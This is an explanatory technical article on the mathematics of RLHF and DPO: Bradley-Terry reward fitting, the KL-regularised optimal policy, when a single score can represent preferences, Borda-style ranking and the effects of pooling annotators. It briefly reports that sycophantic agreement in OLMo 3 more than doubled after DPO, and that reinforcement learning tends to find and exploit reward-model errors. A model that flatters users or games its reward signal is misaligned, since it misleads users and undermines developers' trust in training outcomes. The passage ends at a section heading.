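# Limits of reward maximisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what they leave open for offline alignment

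## How RLHF turns comparisons into a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using people's judgments about which of its answers are better. The model is first trained only to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text, so it may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further, a stage known as post-training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides post-training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example answers to imitate. Preference fine-tuning, the area that RLHF dominates, uses judgments about which answers are better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose answers a program can check.

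Comparisons help most when nobody can write down a single right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that tone, politeness and creativity rarely have one correct response, and that annotators find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. In their running example, two models are asked who the South African president is. One answers Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking because political positions change. An annotator then picks one of the two responses. The resulting record contains the prompt, both responses and the annotator's choice, but not how much better the chosen response was.

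A policy π is a language model treated as a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x. The reference policy π_ref is the starting model, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The responses that people compare come from a sampling policy μ, which may be π_ref or some other model. The preference probability p(y ≻ y') is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y' for the given prompt. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an average over people, so a value of 0.75 may mean that three quarters of annotators firmly choose y and the rest just as firmly choose y'.

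### From comparisons to scores

RLHF in its standard form has two stages, and the first turns comparisons into numbers. It relies on a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a score r(x, y), and that the preference probability depends only on the gap between two scores:

p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

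The logistic function σ converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Conversely, the gap equals the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1 − p)). Chess ratings work the same way, which is why Azar and colleagues call r an Elo score.

Developers do not observe p, only individual picks. They fit a reward model, a network that maps a prompt and a response to one number, by minimising the logistic loss

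L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))],

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser of each recorded comparison. To see why this works, take one pair of responses that many annotators have compared, with the first winning a share p of the time. If the model assigns the pair a gap d, the average loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d). Its slope in d is σ(d) − p, which is zero exactly where the predicted win rate matches the observed one. The fit therefore pushes each gap towards the log-odds of the corresponding preference, and if people's choices do follow the Bradley-Terry form, the estimate converges to the true probabilities as the dataset grows.

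The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. Liu and colleagues note that if the rest of the network were frozen, training would reduce to logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. In practice, developers train the whole network. They also have very few comparisons per prompt, often only one, so the reward model has to generalise across prompts. Lambert gives a figure of 33,000 prompts for the reward-modelling stage of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template for the field.

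The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so it does not determine their absolute level. Adding the same amount f(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x leaves every predicted preference unchanged. If a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another scores 1, we therefore cannot tell from the scores alone which one people liked more.

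### From scores to a policy

The second stage trains the policy to produce responses with high scores, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. The objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

with prompts from a dataset and responses from π. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average, over responses that π produces, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that are rare under π_ref. The number β > 0 sets the price of that movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

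Text is discrete, so one cannot directly differentiate the expected score through the choice of words. Developers usually use reinforcement learning instead, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely while keeping each update small. Most implementations treat a whole response as one action with one reward, which makes the problem much simpler than classical reinforcement learning problems with long sequences of moves.

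The objective nevertheless has an exact solution on paper. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Writing the penalty as an average over π and collecting terms gives

E[r(y)] − β·E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = −β·E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)))].

The quantity under π(y) on the right looks like a target distribution, except that its values do not sum to one. Let Z be their sum over all responses, and define

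π_r(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This is a proper distribution, and the objective becomes −β·KL(π‖π_r) + β log Z. The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π_r is the unique optimal policy.

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Responses that π_ref never produces stay at zero probability, whatever their reward. The formula describes the target more than it provides a way to reach it, because Z sums over every possible text. It also assumes that π can be any distribution. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical tutorial, likewise states that the solution holds over the whole policy space, which a particular network may not cover.

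### Three responses, two values of β

Suppose annotators compare three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, and their logarithms are 1.10, 1.10 and 2.20. Because the first two logarithms add up to the third, a single set of scores reproduces all three win rates. If C scores 0, B scores 1.10 and A scores 2.20.

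Suppose also that the reference policy mostly writes the worst answer, with probabilities of 10% for A, 30% for B and 60% for C. At β = 1 the factors exp(r/β) are 9, 3 and 1, so the unscaled weights are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. At β = 0.5 the factors are squared, giving 81, 9 and 1. Dividing the weights at each β by their sum gives the policies below.

| Response | Score | Reference policy | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.5 |
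|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 10% | 37.5% | 71% |
| B | 1.10 | 30% | 37.5% | 24% |
| C | 0 | 60% | 25% | 5% |

At β = 1, the favourite answer, A, is only as likely as B because it started with a third of B's probability. The average score rises from 0.55 under the reference to 1.24, with a divergence of 0.36. Halving β raises the average score to 1.82 and the divergence to 1.21. A policy that always answered A would have the highest average score, 2.20, but its divergence would be log 10, or 2.30. At β = 1, its score minus the divergence penalty would therefore be −0.11, compared with 0.55 for the unchanged reference model.

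Between any two responses, the optimal policy's odds are the reference odds times the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. Suppose three quarters of annotators prefer response A to response B, so the preference odds are 3 to 1. At β = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, those odds become a factor of 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000, and the optimal policy gives A more than 99.99% of the probability.

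### Fitting the policy without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reads the closed form backwards. If every score function has an optimal policy, then the policy can stand for the scores. Taking logarithms of the formula for π_r and solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only gaps, so it cancels. Putting the log-ratios in place of the scores in the logistic loss leaves

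L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

The loss depends only on the probabilities that two language models assign to texts already in the dataset, so training needs no separate reward model and no sampling. Each step raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy ranks incorrectly. Lambert goes through the derivation line by line in *Lecture 6* and concludes that, in practice, DPO combines reward fitting and reinforcement learning into one supervised-style loss.

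At β = 1, the log ratios of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's are 1.32 for A, 0.22 for B and −0.88 for C. Each is the original score minus log Z, which is 0.88. Subtracting one log ratio from another cancels log Z, so the gaps between A and B and between B and C are still 1.10. The predicted win rates are therefore still 75% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 90% for A over C.

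Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO's change of variables loses no generality, so DPO reaches the same optimal policy as the two-stage method, provided that β is positive, π_ref gives every response some probability and the policy can take any form. Their argument assumed that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Azar and colleagues later showed that this assumption is unnecessary. The two optima coincide whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimiser, even if no set of scores reproduces the true preferences. This is because the Bradley-Terry loss of any score function equals the DPO loss of its optimal policy, and every policy is optimal for some score function, so a score function minimises the first loss exactly when its optimal policy minimises the second.

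The result compares only the two methods' optima, which real training runs may not reach because they use networks of limited size and stop early. A minimiser may not even exist, for instance when one response wins every recorded comparison and the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. And where people's preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry form, the theorem guarantees only that both methods target the same compromise, which may be poor.

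### Offline and online training

In offline training, the set of comparisons is complete before training begins. In online training, the current policy generates new responses during training, and people or a judging model compare or score them, so the data change as the policy changes. Standard DPO is offline, but *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an online version in which a reward model scores new responses from the model being trained.

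Two-stage RLHF combines online sampling with offline human evidence, and the literature is inconsistent about which label to use. Many people call the method online because the policy generates new responses during the reinforcement learning stage. But if developers fit the reward model once, to a fixed set of comparisons, its scores on those new responses contain no further information about what people prefer. What a dataset can support depends on that human evidence, not on how the responses are sampled.

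Offline training is attractive because it takes little compute, is repeatable, and lets anyone reuse a public dataset. But when the model that generated the dataset's responses is unavailable, μ and π_ref differ. Rafailov and colleagues reduced this mismatch by first fine-tuning a reference model on the winning responses.

### Two approximations

Azar and colleagues found that RLHF relies on two approximations. The first is that pointwise scores can replace pairwise preferences. In the example above, A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each, so under the Bradley-Terry model A must beat C 90% of the time. If annotators had preferred A to C only 60% of the time, no set of three scores would have fit all three preference rates.

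The second is that a reward model fitted to the collected responses remains accurate on the different responses the trained policy produces. By the closed form, if the reward model scores an unfamiliar response one point too high, the optimal policy multiplies that response's odds by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it will tend to find such errors.

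Azar and colleagues argue that DPO avoids the second approximation, because it has no reward model to extrapolate, but still depends heavily on the first. They are right about the reward model, but DPO still extrapolates. Its loss constrains the policy only on responses in the dataset, so the policy's behaviour on other responses depends on how the network generalises.

### Where offline preference training stands in 2026

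Current training recipes often combine offline preference training with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, are trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, the offline stage, and the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

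The order of reinforcement learning and DPO varies. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of its open model was trained with reinforcement learning, then offline DPO on a static dataset, then online DPO, while the 8-billion version had only online DPO. Other developers skip offline DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, favours reinforcement learning against a reward model so that the reward acts on the policy's own responses. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that a program could check the answer to every prompt in Mellum 2's reinforcement learning data, and that the developers used no learned reward at that stage. Lambert concludes that several comparisons put DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning, but that developers still use it widely because it is simple.

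The preference labels used in RLHF also no longer always come from humans. For OLMo 3, a heuristic labelled 125,000 pairs and a GPT model judged another 125,000. Lambert describes the heuristic as taking the winning response from a large Qwen model and the losing one from a very small Qwen model, so nobody compares the two texts. The mathematics is the same wherever the labels come from, but with these labels p(y ≻ y') describes a judge or a rule, and any claim about human preferences needs a further argument.

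Turning comparisons into a policy thus depends on many assumptions. One number per response must be enough to reproduce the comparisons, and the same numbers must work for annotators who disagree. The sizes of the gaps between these numbers must be meaningful, because the closed form exponentiates them, and the logistic curve must be the right way to infer the gaps from choices. The recorded preferences must be mixed enough for a finite best fit to exist, or β no longer keeps the policy close to π_ref. The highest expected score achievable near π_ref must be what people wanted from the model, and a fixed dataset must contain evidence about the responses the trained policy will write. DPO also requires its equivalence with the two-stage method to hold for real networks and training runs. The most basic assumption is that there should be a reward to maximise, since one could instead ask directly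 which of two policies' responses people prefer.

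## When a single score can represent comparisons

A Bradley-Terry score exists only when the preference probabilities among responses fit together in a precise way. Fix one prompt, and write ℓ(y, y') for the log-odds that annotators prefer y to y'. If a score r reproduces the preferences, then ℓ(y, y') = r(y) − r(y'). Going around a triangle of three responses, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

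ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0.

A Bradley-Terry score exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses, so that ℓ(y, y') + ℓ(y', y₀) + ℓ(y₀, y) = 0, where ℓ(y, y') is the log-odds that y is preferred to y'. If a score exists, each log-odds is the gap between two scores, and the gaps cancel around the triangle. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the converse in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They fix any response y₀ and give every response y the score ℓ(y, y₀). If the sum around the triangle is zero, then ℓ(y, y') = ℓ(y, y₀) − ℓ(y', y₀), which is the gap between the scores of y and y'. Longer loops then also sum to zero, because they can be cut into triangles.

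This is a demanding condition. n responses have n(n − 1)/2 preference probabilities, but n scores have only n − 1 independent gaps (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Ten responses have 45 probabilities and 9 gaps, so the probabilities must satisfy 36 independent equations for scores to represent them.

Suppose three annotators, drawn at random, each judge a different pair from the triangle. Their picks may form a cycle, either A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. The cycle sum is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of these two cycles. The Bradley-Terry model therefore allows picks to form cycles, but requires both directions to be equally likely.

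### A consistent order is not enough

Preferences that run in a circle break the condition. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the example of three responses in a cycle, each of which beats the next with probability 2/3. Each log-odds is log 2, so the cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

Preferences with a clear order can violate the zero-cycle-sum condition by more. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all 90% of the time. Each log-odds is log 9, or 2.20, so the cycle sum is 2.20 + 2.20 − 2.20 = 2.20. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between A and C must equal the A–B gap plus the B–C gap, which gives A odds of 81 to 1 against C, or a win rate of 98.8%.

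These preferences even satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two win rates. Every Bradley-Terry model has this property, as Fang and colleagues note, but preferences can have it without fitting a Bradley-Terry model. The direction of each preference is enough to produce a ranking, but a Bradley-Terry score also requires the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C to sum to the log-odds of A beating C.

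Strengths can fail to add up for ordinary reasons. For example, 10% of annotators might click carelessly or have unusual taste, so that no response, however good, wins more than 90% of the time. Averaging over people can also break the condition, even if each person's scores are consistent.

### Winners and losers in the data

A dataset consists of recorded wins, so one can also state the condition in terms of the records. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) do this in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Let P(y, y') be the probability that a record for the prompt has y as the winner and y' as the loser. They show that a Bradley-Terry score exists exactly when some positive function h satisfies

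P(y, y') / P(y', y) = h(y) / h(y')

for every pair that occurs in the data. The left-hand side is the odds that y beats y', and log h is the score.

A single score is guaranteed to represent the comparisons if the winner and loser are drawn independently. If winners come from a distribution p₊ and losers from p₋, the probability of a record in which y beats y' is P(y, y') = p₊(y)·p₋(y'), and the score is log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). Suppose the source of winners produces A 60% of the time and B 30%, while the source of losers produces A 20% of the time and B 30%. A record in which A beats B has probability 0.18, and one in which B beats A has probability 0.06. The odds are 3 to 1 in favour of A, and the scores are log 3 for A and 0 for B.

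In ordinary annotation, the winner and loser are not independent, because the annotator sees both responses before choosing between them. Independence is sufficient for a single score to represent the comparisons, but it is not necessary. Pukdee and colleagues show only that if a score exists, some dataset with independent winners and losers would have the same preference probabilities. They warn that the model may fit badly when someone makes the winner by editing the loser, since the two texts then depend heavily on each other.

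The heuristic pairs used for OLMo 3 take winners from one model and losers from another, which is close to the case where winners and losers are drawn independently. A Bradley-Terry score fits such data almost by construction, and a response's score equals the log-ratio of its probabilities under the two models. A good fit can therefore result from how developers built the pairs, so it doesn't show whether a single score can represent human preferences.

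### What the fit recovers when no score exists

Training produces scores whether or not the condition holds. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the logistic loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

E[KL(true preference ‖ predicted preference)],

where the average runs over pairs in proportion to how often the data compare them. Each preference here is a two-outcome distribution, y wins or y' wins. Minimising the loss therefore finds the set of Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in this sense, known as the KL projection.

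In the example where all three win rates are 90%, suppose the data contain each pair equally often. The best-fitting scores put A above B and B above C by 1.63 each. They predict win rates of 84% for A over B and for B over C, and 96% for A over C. The scores rank the three correctly, but all three predicted win rates are wrong. If annotators never compared A with C, the scores would reproduce the other two win rates exactly and predict 98.8% for the missing pair. The scores therefore depend on which pairs are compared, even when nobody's preferences change.

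Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on artificial data with 16 items. They altered a Bradley-Terry population so that no score could fit it, without changing its projection, and trained on samples from both populations. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the projection, with typical errors of 0.10 for the original population and 0.07 for the altered one. The predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original population and 6.6 points for the altered one. More data brought the scores closer to the projection, but the projection does not give the altered population's true win rates.

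### Why a larger network does not help

Wills and colleagues measure how far a population is from the Bradley-Terry model by its triangle-curl, I, the average squared cycle sum over prompts and over triples of responses drawn independently from μ. It is zero exactly when the model holds, apart from cases of probability zero. They then bound the excess risk, meaning the lowest logistic loss that scores can achieve minus the loss of a predictor free to give every pair its own probability. If the scores can take any form,

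(δ²/6)·I ≤ excess risk ≤ I/24.

Both bounds assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the order in which annotators see them does not matter. The log-odds must have a finite mean square, which excludes preferences that are certain. The lower bound also requires all true and predicted win rates to lie between δ and 1 − δ, so it applies only to scores within a limited range.

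The factor 1/24 is the product of 1/3 and 1/8. Scoring each response by its average log-odds of being preferred to a draw from μ gives the score differences closest to the true log-odds in mean squared error, and that error is I/3. In the example with three 90% win rates, each of the three log-odds is off by 0.73, a third of the cycle sum of 2.20. The logistic loss has curvature of at most 1/4, so an error of e in the log-odds raises the expected loss by at most e²/8. Averaging this bound over comparisons gives one eighth of I/3, or I/24.

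If the three responses in that example are equally common, three independent draws are all different with probability 2/9. The triangle-curl is therefore 2/9 times 2.20 squared, or 1.07, and the upper bound is 0.045. The actual excess risk is 0.016. With δ = 0.036, which is just small enough to admit the best fit, the lower bound is 0.0002. This shows that the excess risk cannot be zero, but the bound is far below the actual value.

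For networks built from ReLU units, Wills and colleagues bound the excess risk by the sum of two terms. One shrinks to zero as the network grows, if the average log-odds vary smoothly with the prompt and response. The other, I/24, does not depend on the network. When the scores are clipped to a fixed range and preferences stay away from 0% and 100%, the lower bound also applies to networks of every size. The reason is that differences between scores always cancel around a triangle, however large the network. DPO's log-ratios cancel in the same way. A policy network too small to express the best scores would add a separate error.

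Dong and colleagues go further and argue that a richer internal representation can make a reward model worse. A reward model turns each response into a list of features and computes the score from them, so two responses with identical features must receive the same score, and whatever distinguished them is lost. Finer features preserve these distinctions but may reveal triangles that no score can fit. Dong and colleagues split the excess risk exactly into a part due to lost distinctions and a part due to these triangles. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot dialogues, the first part fell and the second rose as they added features, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

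This is weak evidence for preferring smaller representations. An unrestricted scoring function can ignore extra features, so finer features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss over the whole population. In the cycle of 2/3 preferences, for instance, the best scores are all equal, with or without the finer features. The minimum at intermediate sizes must therefore come from how the scores were fitted or restricted. It is safer to conclude that added detail eventually stops helping, because only the triangle-curl remains.

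### The fit ranks responses by average win rate

The projection does more than approximate the preferences. It also imposes a particular way of ranking responses, which one can derive directly from the loss. Suppose both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, and let every response have its own freely adjustable score. The slope of the average loss in r(y) is

μ(y)·E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y ≻ z)],

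where z is a draw from μ. At a minimum the slope is zero for every response that μ can produce, so

E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E[p(y ≻ z)].

The right-hand side is the average win rate of y, the chance that it beats a response drawn from μ. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict, which is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. One response therefore gets a higher fitted score than another exactly when its average win rate is higher.

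*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 study of chess tournaments. Zermelo, like Bradley and Terry after him, assumed that the preferences came from scores. The derivation does not need this assumption, and it matters most when the assumption fails. In voting theory, the average win rate is called the Borda score, after the eighteenth-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda.

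Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. If all three responses are equally common and a response counts as tying with itself, the average win rates are 51% for A, 66% for B and 33% for C. The fit therefore ranks B first, even though A wins a majority against each alternative. With C's score set to 0, A scores 0.78 and B scores 1.47.

| Pair | True win rate | Fitted win rate |
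|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 99% | 81% |

A narrow majority prefers A to B, but the fitted scores imply a two-to-one preference for B. Optimising the policy then amplifies that preference. At β = 0.1, if the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the optimal policy produces B about 1,000 times as often as A.

B can reasonably be ranked first, because it is nearly as popular as A when the two are compared directly and beats C far more reliably than A does. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability, and note the classic objection that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones. The harder problem is that the order depends on μ. If A and B are equally common, B ranks first whenever C makes up more than about 2% of the sampled responses, and A ranks first below that. Adding paraphrases of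 C to the pool can therefore reverse the order of A and B even if nobody's opinion of either changes. If the Bradley-Terry model held, the order would be the same for every μ.

The fit discards everything about the preferences except the average win rates, because only those appear in the equations for the minimum. Two populations with the same averages therefore get the same scores. Annotators in a 2/3 cycle have strong collective preferences about every pair, but their average win rates are all 50%, so they get the same scores as annotators who choose by tossing a coin.

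Two common practices change the result. Some developers collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. Under that rule, A would come first. Developers may also pair responses selectively, for instance strong answers with other strong answers. Each response's predicted average win rate then matches its actual one only over the opponents it faced. A response with a modest win rate against strong opponents can therefore outrank one with a high win rate against weak ones, as in chess ratings. A real reward model also shares its parameters across prompts, so even these averages match only approximately for any single prompt.

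### Which comparisons fix the scores

The responses to a prompt form a graph, with a line between any two that annotators compared. The comparisons fix the gap between two responses' scores if and only if a path of lines connects them. If annotators compared only A with B and C with D, adding 100 to the scores of both C and D would not change any prediction about the data. Fang and colleagues therefore list a connected graph, in which a path links every pair of responses, as a necessary condition for a global ranking.

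Responses to a single prompt may split into several groups, with no direct comparisons between groups in the data. A reward model still gives every response a definite score, because its network generalises from other texts. The difference in scores between two groups then depends on that generalisation and on the details of training.

Even within a group, some gaps may be poorly determined. If one lightly sampled comparison is the only link between two large clusters, an error in that comparison shifts every gap between them. Pukdee and colleagues define a connectivity degree to measure this weakness, based on how much two candidate score functions can differ on the responses of interest while making nearly the same predictions on the compared pairs. When the degree is low, very different scores fit the data almost equally well. Their bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional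 to this degree.

They computed this number for four public datasets. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each dataset and tested all four models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions.

| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Average score gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
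| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with many safety-related comparisons had low connectivity to the test prompts and did worst. But SHP had the highest connectivity and came second, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead to its larger score gaps. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and score gaps. The test labels also came from another reward model, so they followed a single score by construction, and the experiment could not detect any harm from preferences that no single score can represent.

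### How often real preferences break the condition

Most preference datasets cannot be used to test whether a single score represents the comparisons, because they contain only one comparison per prompt. A single pair has no triangle of comparisons to check, so some score always reproduces its win rate. More generally, Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their tests have no power when the compared pairs form a tree, a connected graph without loops. A perfect fit to such data is no evidence for the model, because any violation would appear only in comparisons that nobody made.

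When researchers do collect all three comparisons, they often count how many triples of single judgments form a cycle. This count is a poor way to tell whether the Bradley-Terry condition holds. The table below gives the share of triples that would form a cycle if a different, randomly drawn annotator judged each pair once.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Cycle sum | Triples that form a cycle |
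|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 0 | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.20 | 9% |
| 51% | 99% | 51% | 4.60 | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% |

The preferences in the top row satisfy the condition exactly but produce more cycles than those in the second row, which violate it. Complete indifference produces as many cycles as the case in which the fit reverses a majority.

Published cycle rates for AI judges fall in the same range. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of judgments on long answers to questions, the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports 2% for GPT-4o labels on another dataset, using a method that averages over the judge's possible ratings. It also found that letting judges reason before comparing two responses made them more accurate but produced more cycles. If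 a judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, a cycle in its verdicts means its preferences are circular, but if its verdicts vary, some cycles are noise. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the models it compared were of similar quality, which is where noise would affect verdicts most, although GPT-3.5-Turbo did not show this pattern.

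Human judgments are noisy too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. A person who had a fixed ranking but followed it in only 80% of picks would repeat their choices at the same rate, and their picks would form cycles in 16% of triples. The sample is small, but it shows why a cycle is weak evidence of circular preferences when a person has judged each pair only once.

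A direct test needs many judgments of the same pairs. The closest large source is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) repeatedly split its votes in half, fitted scores to one half, measured the misfit on the other, and compared it with a threshold that 95% of simulated Bradley-Terry datasets stayed below. About 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold for small groups of the most frequently compared models, and about 60% did for the top 21 models. The departure from a single score therefore becomes detectable as the group grows. Part of it may come from a habit of favouring the first answer rather than from cycles, because Makur and Singh kept track of which model's answer appeared first and their test counts that habit as misfit too.

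An earlier analysis of Arena votes, *Ranking Unraveled* (2024), looked at triples in which one model beat a second by majority and the second beat a third. The fitted Bradley-Terry ranking kept all three in that order in 77% of cases. In the other 23%, it contradicted at least one of the majorities, though some of those rested on few votes. Both analyses compare whole models, whose win rates average over many prompts, so they do not show how often the condition fails among responses to a single prompt, which are what a reward model must score.

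Measuring that directly would take many judgments. If all three true win rates are 90%, ten judgments per pair give the estimated cycle sum a standard error of about 1.8, almost as large as the true value of 2.2. A hundred judgments per pair reduce the standard error to about 0.6, which is small enough to detect the violation but requires 300 judgments for one triangle. Wills and colleagues list a practical estimator of triangle-curl as future work.

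Some developers acknowledge that the Bradley-Terry model is an approximation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes it as a smooth surrogate for preferences that are noisy and partly circular. Its data pipeline finds labels that contradict a reward model aligned with human judgments, and corrects them or gives them less weight. This can remove mistakes but also real preferences that no single score can represent, and the cleaned data will then fit the Bradley-Terry model better than the annotators' actual preferences do.

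## What is lost when many people share one reward

Even if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, their pooled comparisons can violate it. Suppose half the annotators score responses A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half score all three at 0. The pooled win rate for each pair is the average of the two groups' win rates.

| Pair | First group | Second group | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
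|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| B over C | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| A over C | 98.2% | 50% | 74.1% | 1.05 |

A single score can reproduce these win rates only if the log-odds of A over C are 1.60, a win rate of 83%. The actual log-odds are 1.05, so the cycle sum is 0.55 instead of zero. Stronger preferences in the first group would not fix this, because the indifferent half picks C half the time, which limits A's win rate to 75%. The mismatch arises because pooling averages probabilities, while Bradley-Terry scores add in log-odds, and the logistic function relating the two is nonlinear.

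Pooling preferences can also create cycles that no individual annotator's preferences contain. If three equal groups of annotators always follow the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

### A perfect fit can still lower average welfare

The split of the excess risk that Dong and colleagues derive shows how much of the misfit comes from pooling. Let p̃ be the pooled preference averaged over all pairs of responses that look the same to the reward model. Then

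excess risk = E[KL(p‖p̃)] + E[KL(p̃‖σ(r(y) − r(y')))].

The first term is the representation error, which comes from differences between responses that the features don't capture. The second is the aggregation error, which comes from fitting p̃ with one set of scores. In the cycle of 2/3 preferences, suppose all three responses are equally common. If A and C have the same features, p̃ is 1/2 for every pair, so the representation error is 0.038 and equal scores give zero aggregation error. If all three responses have different features, the representation error is zero and the best scores give an aggregation error of 0.038. The total is 0.038 in both cases.

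Both of Dong and colleagues' error terms compare the reward model with the best possible prediction of pooled preferences, and neither measures whether following those preferences would make people better off. Suppose 60% of annotators score A two points above B, and 40% score A ten points below B. If scores measure welfare and one point means the same for everyone, replacing B with A lowers average welfare by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 points. Yet A wins 0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−10), or 52.8%, of comparisons. A reward model can match that rate exactly by scoring A about 0.11 above B, which makes both error terms zero. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, the optimal policy for this reward model at β = 0.1 writes A 76% of the time.

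The logistic curve flattens for large gaps, so a person who loses a great deal from A has hardly more influence than one who loses a moderate amount. If the minority lost 3 points instead of 10, average welfare would be the same under A and B, and A would win 54.7% of comparisons. Increasing the loss from 3 points to 10 lowers A's win rate by less than two percentage points.

### Annotators' circumstances as hidden context

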